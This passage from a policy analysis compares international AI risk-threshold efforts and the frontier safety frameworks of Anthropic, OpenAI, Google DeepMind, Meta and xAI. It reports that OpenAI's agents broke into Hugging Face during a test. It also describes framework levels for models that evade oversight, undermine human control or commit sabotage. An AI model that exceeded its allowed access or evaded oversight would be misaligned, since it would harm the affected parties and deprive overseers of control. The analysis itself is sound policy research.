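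The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes did agree on a text about risk, which the EU's AI Office coordinated with Britain, according to a European Commission notice. The *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) lists six qualities of a good risk assessment and mentions thresholds under the first, "actionable". An assessment should inform decisions about mitigations, "for example" by comparing the estimated risk with tolerance levels or thresholds. Risk tolerance "can be defined in advance", and assessors can use example scenarios to illustrate when a risk would meet it.

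This method is sensible, and it goes further than the ministers did in one respect, because a tolerance concerns how much risk is acceptable and not only when risk becomes severe. But the institutes treated tolerance levels as an optional tool, gave no value for one, and didn't say whose tolerance they meant. They also left each member the "flexibility" to conduct and adapt its own risk assessments and trade-offs between risk and benefit, so ten governments could follow the statement exactly and each set a different limit.

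The institutes had a technical reason to agree on testing methods before thresholds. Before the meeting, American, British and Singaporean experts had led a joint test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, covering general academic knowledge, multilingual ability and a kind of factual error. They found that small differences in how testers set up an evaluation could affect the results. If two governments adopt the same capability threshold but test for it slightly differently, one may find that a model has crossed it and the other that it hasn't.

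Still, thresholds were not the meeting's priority. Its three topics were synthetic content (such as AI-generated images and fraud), model testing, and risk assessment. The new money, more than $11 million from governments and philanthropies, went to research on synthetic content. The members planned to discuss how to advance the work on risk assessment before Paris.

The second meeting, on 21 and 22 November, was for the companies. Britain's safety institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI invited about 100 people from the Seoul signatories and research organisations to discuss how to write safety frameworks. The UK government's *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit* listed methods for setting risk thresholds as a suggested topic.

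The call for submissions in the UK AI Security Institute's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* suggests that the organisers thought little was settled. They asked how companies currently defined thresholds for intolerable risk, how anyone could check that a threshold was adequate, and whether thresholds should depend only on capabilities. They also asked "Who should set thresholds and why?", though the Seoul commitments had already left that to the companies. Another question was how large the various risks currently were. Without at least a rough answer, nobody could tell whether a given threshold would stop every frontier model or none.

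### Paris

France had meanwhile sought public input on the agenda. *Consultations ahead of the AI Summit*, an announcement by the organisers, describes two open consultations that French universities and civil-society groups ran between September and December 2024. More than 10,000 citizens and 200 experts took part. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, consulted the experts and reported the results in January 2025.

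According to The Future Society's *Citizens and Experts Unite*, experts from five continents had strongly supported "clear thresholds for oversight" and a public report card on whether AI companies keep their commitments. A threshold for oversight determines which systems get scrutiny. It can be based on compute or capability, and can be set without any view on how much risk is acceptable. The experts' request was therefore more modest than the companies' promise, though it might have been easier for governments to grant.

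The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, asked for something closer to an actual limit. In *AI risk thresholds*, it called on the summit to start a process for setting standard international risk thresholds, arguing that many other high-risk industries define theirs internationally and then adopt them through national rules or treaties. Nuclear power is an awkward example for that argument, because two countries with decades of experience of the technology limit different quantities. Britain limits the risk to a person, while the United States, according to Behrens and Özcan, limits damage to a reactor core.

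The most direct attempt to follow up the ministers' promise was a two-hour session on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened. The OECD and Britain's safety institute held it in Palaiseau, outside Paris, as an official side event. The programme, the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), cites the ambition that 27 countries and the EU had agreed in Seoul. Karine Perset, head of the OECD's AI division, presented the survey. Two panels followed, with speakers from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, and an aerospace engineer.

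Much of the discussion was about whether AI could use a probabilistic limit like aviation's. According to the organisers' write-up on the OECD's website, participants saw two obstacles. Frontier systems are new and keep changing, so there is little record of past incidents from which to estimate a rate. They are also general-purpose, so one model could cause harm in many ways. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people in it began to discuss thresholds.

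The pushback is fair when it comes to accidents. Inexperience doesn't prevent a regulator from choosing a limit, and nuclear engineers could estimate the chance of a rare accident from the failure rates of pumps and valves without waiting for one to happen. But the worry about misuse remains, since Britain's nuclear regulator doesn't use numerical estimates for deliberate attacks.

Participants also struggled to translate between a limit on risk and a limit on capability, a link that private-sector experts in the survey had been reluctant to endorse. They warned that using numbers can obscure the value judgements in any decision about how safe is safe enough. The write-up ends with open questions, including what to do when a model crosses a threshold. The session produced no draft threshold, which was perhaps too much to expect in two hours, but it took place nine months after the ministers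 had set themselves the task and three days before their target date.

The AI Action Summit itself, on 10 and 11 February, did not address thresholds. In the safety passage of its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, "note the voluntary commitments launched there" and promise further work on information integrity and transparency. They don't adopt a threshold, announce a proposal for one or set a new date. China signed this statement, but Britain and the United States did not. Both had signed the Seoul statement with its promise on thresholds, which China had not. Of the first three summits, Bletchley was the only one where China and the United States signed the same text, and that text contained no promise to set thresholds.

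Critics mostly blamed the host, France, which had renamed the event an "action" summit. The CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes the change as a shift from safety to the adoption of AI, with President Emmanuel Macron wanting to convey optimism and opportunity. According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised", and participating organisations had to present company safety frameworks in hastily arranged hotel rooms around the city. A second RUSI commentary, *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, adds that the official programme included no follow-up with the companies that had promised frameworks by the date of the summit. The summit would have been the natural place to ask why six of the sixteen original signatories had published none.

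The declaration itself drew harsher criticism. After a draft leaked, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called its failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude" (quoted in Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*). Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told a columnist that ambiguous pledges were a step backwards. The column, published in the Taipei Times (2025), argued that the summit should have produced clearer thresholds for the capability levels that trigger further audits, but even it did not call for a limit on risk.

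The change of host explains why nobody presented a proposal on the main stage, but not why none existed. By November 2024 the ten safety institutes had already settled on a text that left every member free to make its own trade-offs, a decision that had little to do with France's branding of the summit. The survey respondents doubted that anyone could estimate the risks reliably, and the experts at Palaiseau hadn't worked out how to connect a risk limit to a capability test. A more sympathetic host would probably have secured a paragraph renewing the ambition, and perhaps a somewhat longer list of capabilities than the one from Seoul, but a numerical threshold seems unlikely.

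Six months after the Paris summit, Schuett and colleagues wrote that it "remains unclear what specific thresholds would be appropriate and how they should be set". The ministers' statement had set no deadline after Paris, so nothing on thresholds was due at the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026.

### Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a separate "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the United States and China, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump and his officials call AI in general "superintelligence", or SI. The dialogue covers the technology's risks and benefits and includes a channel for reporting incidents (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). On paper, it has an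 advantage over the Seoul statement because it includes China, which never signed that statement.

US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent gave the most detailed description of the agenda in a speech that the Russian state outlet Sputnik covered on 11 November. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (Sputnik, 2026), he said the two governments are setting up a direct channel to warn each other promptly of serious AI incidents. They also expect to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release.

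Neither item is a threshold, though each could lead to one. Officials on both sides will have to decide which incidents are serious enough to report, and if they define these by a number of deaths or an amount of damage, they will have a shared harm threshold. But it would apply after the harm had happened, and would determine only whether one government notifies the other. The exchange on testing is closer to what the ministers intended in Seoul, since two governments that test models in similar ways could at least agree on whether a model has a given capability. Bessent did not mention any level of risk or capability at which either country would stop a release.

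Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua gave a more general account, reporting that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

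Bessent's version resembles a red line more than a risk threshold, because it would rule out a use of AI however small the estimated risk. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government put it in a written statement after the talks, so it rests on his word. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

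The American position makes an agreed limit on risk unlikely for now. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, though he also said at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that "we have to watch it". An internationally agreed threshold that could halt an American model would almost certainly count as the kind of regulation he opposes. An incident hotline and an exchange of testing methods leave each government free to decide which risks it will tolerate.

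## Capability thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Each company still decides for itself when a model is too dangerous to release, because there is no government limit to follow. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use capability thresholds to decide, and some of their models crossed those thresholds in 2026.

Of the three companies' frameworks in force in late 2026, the oldest is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, from April 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.4, from 8 July. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, from 17 April, which was still the newest on the company's website in late July.

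OpenAI has announced a replacement for its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported the plan on 18 August, a month after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI had apparently not published the new version by early December. A companion document that OpenAI wrote in May for legal purposes (OpenAI, 2026) keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation, so the thresholds from April 2025 still apply.

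### The thresholds

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | **CB-1:** significantly helps people with a basic technical background make and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. **CB-2:** substitutes for the few world-leading specialists needed to develop novel weapons with potential for catastrophic harm | **High:** gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. **Critical:** enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human intervention | **CBRN uplift level 1:** helps actors with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
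| Cyberattack | None | **High:** automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. **Critical:** finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out novel attacks on such targets from a general goal | **Cyber uplift level 1:** helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale |
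| AI research | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation | **High:** has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. **Critical:** is a superhuman research scientist, or delivers a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | **Acceleration level 1:** has been used to make AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. **Automation level 1:** can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost |

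The three companies agree most closely on biological and chemical weapons. All three are concerned about AI helping people who couldn't otherwise make such a weapon, and Anthropic and OpenAI add a higher level for novel weapons. They measure this help against a fixed point in the past. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for novel weapons, with the best models of 2023. This keeps rivals' latest releases out of the comparison, though all three companies consider those releases when they decide what safeguards a model needs.

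Google DeepMind also has an early tier, Tracked Capability Levels, which it added to its framework in April 2026 (Google DeepMind, 2025). One level covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks that could do significant but not severe harm. Another covers models that are aware enough of their situation, and good enough at avoiding oversight, that the company can't rule out that they will significantly undermine human control. Anthropic's nearest equivalent is a threshold for AI systems that an organisation relies on heavily and that could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely.

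Anthropic's lack of a cyber threshold is the largest gap in the table. The first model that OpenAI placed at its Critical level was put there because of its hacking ability, and an Anthropic model with the same ability would cross no threshold in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic might still discuss the danger in the Risk Reports it now publishes every three to six months, because these reports must cover at least the four dangers in its policy but can also cover others.

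Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set different thresholds for what looks like the same danger, the acceleration of AI research by AI. If automated research tripled the pace of progress at each company, Anthropic would exceed its threshold of a doubling, while OpenAI would remain below the fivefold speed-up in its Critical level. Whether Google DeepMind had reached its threshold would depend on how the word "substantially" in that threshold is interpreted.

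### How a company decides that a model has crossed

Google DeepMind tests a new model before its first external release, using what it calls early warning evaluations. Each Critical Capability Level has an "alert threshold" slightly below it, because a model could otherwise pass the level between two rounds of testing. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company analyses it more closely and prepares a response plan, usually with extra safeguards. If the company concludes that the model is still far from the dangerous level and its risks remain acceptable, the plan can include moving the alert threshold. This is reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether the company moved the threshold for that reason or only because a model had reached it.

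OpenAI combines automated tests, which approximate the dangerous capability, with slower investigations by experts. The process can move quickly. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reported test results from "the past few days" on Astra, a then-unreleased model. Based on these results and expert assessments, the company had concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability. It ran further evaluations before making a firm designation on 1 September.

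Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified evaluations in October 2024 because they could miss new risks or indicate too early that a model had crossed a threshold, and because its best tests were changing too fast to fix in a policy. Since then, it has asked its staff to argue from all the available evidence whether a model has crossed a threshold. The drawback is that these judgments can be subjective. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

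Anthropic has since revised the AI research threshold twice in under five months to try to make it more precise. Version 3.0, released in February, referred to compressing two years of AI progress from 2018 to 2024 into one. Readers weren't sure whether this meant doubling researchers' output or doubling the resulting progress. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress, which doesn't necessarily double when researchers' productivity does. The July version includes a worked example. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times more efficient, the combined improvement is ninefold. Two such years give an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), so the pace has doubled when developers achieve about that much in one year.

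In the July version, Anthropic also specified that the threshold is not crossed if AI assistance only offsets a slowdown. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its old pace as easy gains ran out, and AI assistance doubled it, the threshold would not be crossed even though AI would account for half of all progress. Anthropic reasoned that the trend would probably continue in that case rather than accelerate, and the threshold is meant to identify the start of runaway acceleration.

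That choice could matter soon. In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. If the comparison is with how fast they would have improved without that help, the finding doesn't cross the July threshold, which also requires the pace to be double the fastest that Anthropic had seen over at least three model generations before AI contributed much.

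Anthropic may have decided that it is close enough to a capability threshold to act. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary on a Swedish news site, cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic activated part of its policy just before its stock-market listing. The timing suggests that this was the AI research threshold, but a second-hand summary is weak evidence for that.

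### From severe harm to a capability level

OpenAI is the only one of the three companies whose framework puts figures on the severe harm it wants to prevent. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

OpenAI mainly uses this definition to choose which dangers deserve a threshold. A danger qualifies if, among other things, someone can describe a plausible path from the capability to severe harm. OpenAI included persuasion in the first version of the framework but dropped it from version 2, arguing that its risks don't fit the criteria. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. The old Critical level had described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, which is hard to dismiss as a minor danger.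 Google DeepMind still has a level for harmful manipulation, though it calls the level exploratory.

Once OpenAI has chosen its categories, the figures drop out and the High and Critical levels describe only what a model can do. Between "this model can break into many well-defended systems by itself" and "somebody does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage" there are several steps, each with its own probability. A risk model for Astra would need at least these:

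1. How many groups a year would try to use the model for a major attack?
2. How often would an attempt get past the safeguards and succeed in breaking in?
3. How often would a successful break-in cause damage on that scale?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 groups try each year, 2% of attempts succeed, and one success in 1,000 causes severe harm. The chance of severe harm is then 50 × 0.02 × 0.001, or 0.1% a year. If instead 500 groups try, 10% of attempts succeed, and one success in 100 causes severe harm, there is an average of one severe event every two years, and about a 39% chance of at least one in any given year.

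Astra is the same model in both cases, and OpenAI would place it at Critical in both. A test of its hacking skills can't distinguish between the cases. Somebody has to estimate the yearly chance of severe harm and decide what chance is acceptable. OpenAI's framework doesn't include either number.

OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents this as a stronger requirement than before, but it doesn't specify how low the risk must be. When version 2 appeared, the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised its structure but similarly objected that the sections on safeguards include no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Under the 2023 version, a model needed a grade of "medium" or below for release, and an outsider could at least ask whether it had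 received one.

When OpenAI decides that a Critical model is safe enough to release with safeguards but not without them, it has already judged how likely harm is. It could publish that judgement as a range. OpenAI could object, as Britain's nuclear regulator does, that nobody can reliably put numbers on deliberate attacks, but the range could be as wide as that uncertainty requires.

### What happened when models crossed

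OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level in any category. OpenAI said that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

Version 2 requires OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level, but only until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The company had paused some training in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 3 September, two days after the designation and 27 days after its first warning, it began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI limits the full cyber functions to a small group of testers.

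The threshold triggered safeguards, as OpenAI intended. It probably led to stronger protection for Astra and a delay of a few weeks. This approach isn't necessarily lax, since a well-guarded Astra may be less dangerous than a weaker model with no safeguards. However, the release then depended on whether the safeguards were good enough, and OpenAI both set that standard and judged whether they met it.

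Anthropic's September decision changed even less. The company judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1, its threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for novel ones. For a CB-1 model, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve protections it first activated in May 2025. These include filters that block dangerous requests and answers, checks on users exempt from the filters, rewards for people who find ways around them, and security for the model's weights. An earlier model had already triggered these protections, and they carried over to Opus 5.5.

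Reaching CB-2 wouldn't have blocked the release either. At that level, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses, identify the most worrying routes to a novel weapon, and recommend ways for policymakers to detect and respond to them. Its policy separately recommends that all developers at that level make a strong argument that their models won't make such attacks significantly more likely. This would probably require security against well-resourced attackers, roughly at the fourth of the five levels defined by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Anthropic doesn't promise to provide that level of security itself.

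In May 2026 Anthropic also moved the boundary between its two weapons thresholds, rewriting CB-2 "to better track the threat model of concern". According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a note by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, the old wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new wording requires a model that can stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, from designing the weapon to using it. Anthropic called this a clarification, according to the note. The new wording describes a more specific danger, but it also looks harder to reach, and the "not CB-2" verdicts from April and September were based on different wordings.

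Capability thresholds did not prompt the clearest decisions to hold a model back in 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) reports that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has required a safety review before a model moves from sandboxed training to use by its own staff, and another before public release. It also now uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The reviews cover what a model can do, how it behaves, and whether OpenAI can monitor and contain it. If OpenAI writes them into its new framework, they could matter more than any change to the High and Critical levels.

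### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's thresholds were closer to a stopping point. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Anthropic originally pledged to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate mitigations in place before reaching the next capability level.

An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force in May 2025, allowed the company to use interim measures that gave the same assurance if a model needed stronger safeguards that weren't ready. If those measures failed, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use, or delete its weights if the problem was security. It also wouldn't train models of equal or greater capability until the required security was in place. But if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own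 requirements, provided it acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate.

The new edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, made the dependence on rivals a basic feature of the policy. Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of other companies from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Its description of what would keep catastrophic risk reliably low is now in the recommendations.

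Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on every developer, so if Anthropic paused and others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace. Anthropic would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic (2026) also presented the rewrite as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The new Risk Reports help with this because they must cover the absolute risk that remains after mitigations and explain why Anthropic believes the benefits justify it.

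Two commitments to delay survive:

- **Anthropic in the lead.** If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Careful competitors.** If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, it will delay until its own protections match or exceed theirs.

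Both commitments are narrower than they look. "Highly capable" means past the AI research threshold, so a model that could help someone develop a novel biological weapon doesn't trigger either commitment unless it can also transform AI research. Both also require strong or clear evidence about other companies' models, which those companies mostly keep secret. Anthropic hasn't promised to wait when the evidence is unclear. Neither commitment covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the case people worry about most. That case fairly describes 2026, with several companies near the frontier and xAI's safety framework earning a D from the Future of Life Institute's reviewers in July.

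Critics have objected to the change in principle as well as in its details. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed the new policy, which he said "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop", among the Anthropic actions he thought hard to square with its stated mission. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with his own list, which according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* included very strict filtering of biology questions and delaying the release of a model called Mythos. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices cost Anthropic a good deal, but thinks outside circumstances forced several of them.

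Amodei's list is good evidence that Anthropic does give things up for safety. It is a weaker answer to Calvin's point about the policy, because a pledge matters most when a company would rather not keep it. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but any company can do that without a policy.

Anthropic used the freedom in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive set out several voluntary steps, which The Straits Times reported. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, though Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. It has also postponed starting to train its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. In the meantime, it moved staff to security work and fixed more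 than 18,000 issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

Anthropic has shown that it will sometimes slow down on its own, even with rivals close behind. That weakens its argument that a company can't risk doing so, at least for delays of a few weeks. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that such good practice is enough. He thinks Anthropic's strategy of setting an example leads other companies to race towards more powerful AI as well as better safety, and that even Anthropic's own safety standard remains "woefully inadequate".

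### When a rival is less careful

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also let a competitor's conduct loosen their requirements.

OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires of itself. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The last condition would still allow OpenAI's safeguards to be weaker than those of every developer except that one.

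Google DeepMind's ordinary assessment of every model that has passed a misuse threshold includes judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In making that judgment, the company can consider what other public models can do and how well their developers safeguard them. If a rival's model is just as capable and has few safeguards, releasing Google's adds little risk. Google DeepMind also recommends a security level for protecting model weights at each threshold, but can accept less if its protection matches what other companies give similar models. It doesn't promise to announce when it has relied on either comparison.

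Anthropic allows the same reasoning in its Risk Reports but requires more disclosure. If it judges the industry's risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own share of that risk is small, it must explain how the comparison with rivals affected its decision. If the argument plays a major role, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose the board, must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide.

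The reasoning is sound for a single company but bad for a whole industry. If five developers have similar models on the market, each can correctly say that withdrawing its own would barely reduce the danger. All five models then stay on the market, and the full risk that any one of them would have created remains.

### The four-part test

| | Size of harm | Numerical probability | Period and unit | Decision |
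|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Partly: CB-2 concerns harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse | None | No period for the risk; Risk Reports cover all its publicly deployed models | Apply safeguards and publish an assessment; delay only in two scenarios |
| OpenAI | Yes: thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | None | The unit is a model; no period | Safeguards before release at High, and also during development at Critical |
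| Google DeepMind | No: "severe" has no figure | None | The unit is a model; no period | No external release until an internal body accepts the remaining risk |

None of the three frameworks passes. Anthropic's comparison with COVID-19 gives a rough size for the harm, since the pandemic killed at least seven million people by official counts, but it applies only to novel weapons. Elsewhere Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning, with examples such as existential threats, and declines to adopt a numerical definition from any law. Its unit is the best of the three because it covers the combined risk of the company's public models.

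Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to a risk threshold, because "expected harm" is a term from probability. It normally means the size of a harm multiplied by its likelihood, so a 1% chance of 100,000 deaths is an expected harm of 1,000 deaths. A limit in those terms would be easy to state, but the company gives no figure for "severe", so nobody outside it can tell whether 1,000 expected deaths would count as severe.

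Google DeepMind's decision rule is also narrower than the Seoul promise, which covered development as well as release. For misuse, the company requires safeguards only before external release, so it can keep using and developing a model past the threshold internally if the model's weights are adequately secured. For AI research, it also requires safeguards before high-risk internal uses, but not before further development. An internal body decides on release. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the framework's new section on company governance thin and the external accountability limited.

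OpenAI would need to add the least to pass, only a probability and a period, for example a 0.1% chance per model per year. Of the three companies, Anthropic has promised the most of the analysis that such a limit would need. According to its website, its Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but its policy doesn't require a numerical estimate or set a numerical limit on the total risk.

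## Meta's outcomes and xAI's test scores

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set most of their thresholds by what a model can do. Meta starts from the catastrophes it wants to prevent and asks how much a model would contribute to one. xAI set unusually precise thresholds in the form of pass marks on two tests, but removed them in June 2026.

### How Meta works back from a catastrophe

In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta (2025) lists catastrophic outcomes involving cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. An outcome makes the list only if it is plausible, devastating, impossible to achieve with existing tools, and either immediate or beyond remedy. For each one, Meta describes "threat scenarios" that might be enough to bring it about. One of the cyber outcomes works like this:

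- **Outcome:** An automated attack takes over a large company's network from start to finish, even though the company follows best security practice, such as installing every software patch.
- **Threat scenario:** AI runs the whole operation, for a purpose such as ransom or stealing the company's most valuable intellectual property. It breaks in, finds sensitive data, gains higher privileges, moves between machines and copies the data out. It does this quickly, or for far less than such services cost on the black market.
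- **Enabling capability:** The model reliably solves complex hacking challenges at the level of a professional.

Testers first check whether a model has the enabling capabilities. If it does, they test whether it would "uniquely enable" the scenario, meaning that the scenario would not happen without that model. Meta then assigns the model to one of three levels. It rewrote the levels on 7 April 2026 in version 2 of the framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which appears to still be in force.

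| Level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta can't mitigate the risk. **Stop development** | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta can't mitigate the risk. **Develop with mitigations** |
| High | Gives significant uplift towards a scenario but doesn't enable one. **Do not release** | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario. **Deploy with mitigations** |
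| Moderate (2026: "moderate or lower") | Gives no significant uplift. **Release** | Could not substantially contribute to a scenario. **Deploy** |

Meta calls these levels risk thresholds, but none includes a likelihood of harm. They are closer to capability thresholds, where the capability is carrying out a whole scenario. Meta justifies this approach by arguing that catastrophes stay the same while capabilities change, and that a single capability can make a model look more dangerous than it is. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, similarly describes outcome-based thresholds as effective proxies for risk.

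The 2025 version's weak point was the word "uniquely". If a rival's model could run the same attack, Meta's model would not be Critical, because the scenario could happen without it. It wouldn't be High either, because that level covers only models that don't enable any scenario. Two equally dangerous models from different companies could therefore each fall outside both definitions.

Meta's framework also allowed a model to move down from Critical to High. Meta would pause development and look for other barriers to the catastrophe. If it found any, it would add them to the framework as new scenarios and reassess the model. That makes some sense, since a successful attack in a simulation doesn't prove that a catastrophe would follow. But it means Meta could change the threshold after a model had crossed it.

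### What Meta changed

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presents the new version as more rigorous, which is fair for the triggers. A model now needs only to be "a material factor" in a scenario to count as High. In the cyber scenario above, the target now has only the defences typical of its kind, and the AI no longer has to run the whole attack, though the attack must now cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, had complained that the old threshold for cyber outcomes seemed very high.

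Meta also partly fixed the problem with rivals' releases. It now asks whether an outcome is possible with existing tools, excluding general-purpose AI, so a competitor's release can't stop an outcome from counting as new. It added loss of control as a third danger, named the two officers responsible for decisions, and promised to publish a report on each frontier release.

Meta softened the labels for its responses to crossing a threshold, including changing "stop" to "develop with mitigations". The practical change is smaller than the labels suggest, because the 2025 version also let Meta resume development once it had adequate mitigations. Under the new version, Meta will continue developing a Critical model only after completing its risk assessments and validating safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate. Taken literally, that still requires a pause. But Meta deleted its explicit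 promise to "stop development", and the table of levels now allows development if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which it doesn't define.

According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026), Muse Spark 1.1 reached High before mitigations, though not for loss of control. Meta released the model after concluding that its safeguards had reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower" in every area. Meta's standard for adequate safeguards is clearer than those in many frameworks, though Meta itself decides whether a model meets it. The protected model should be no more dangerous than one that couldn't substantially contribute to a scenario.

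### xAI's two pass marks

xAI's February 2025 draft applied only to future models it was not yet developing. In the final version from August, its Risk Management Framework, xAI (2025) set two "risk acceptance criteria" for deploying a system.

The first test uses a set of harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry, which xAI put together with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions. xAI's restricted topics include planning a weapon, getting around controls on supplies, and laboratory methods for working with dangerous pathogens. The test measures a safeguard, since a model may refuse questions it is able to answer.

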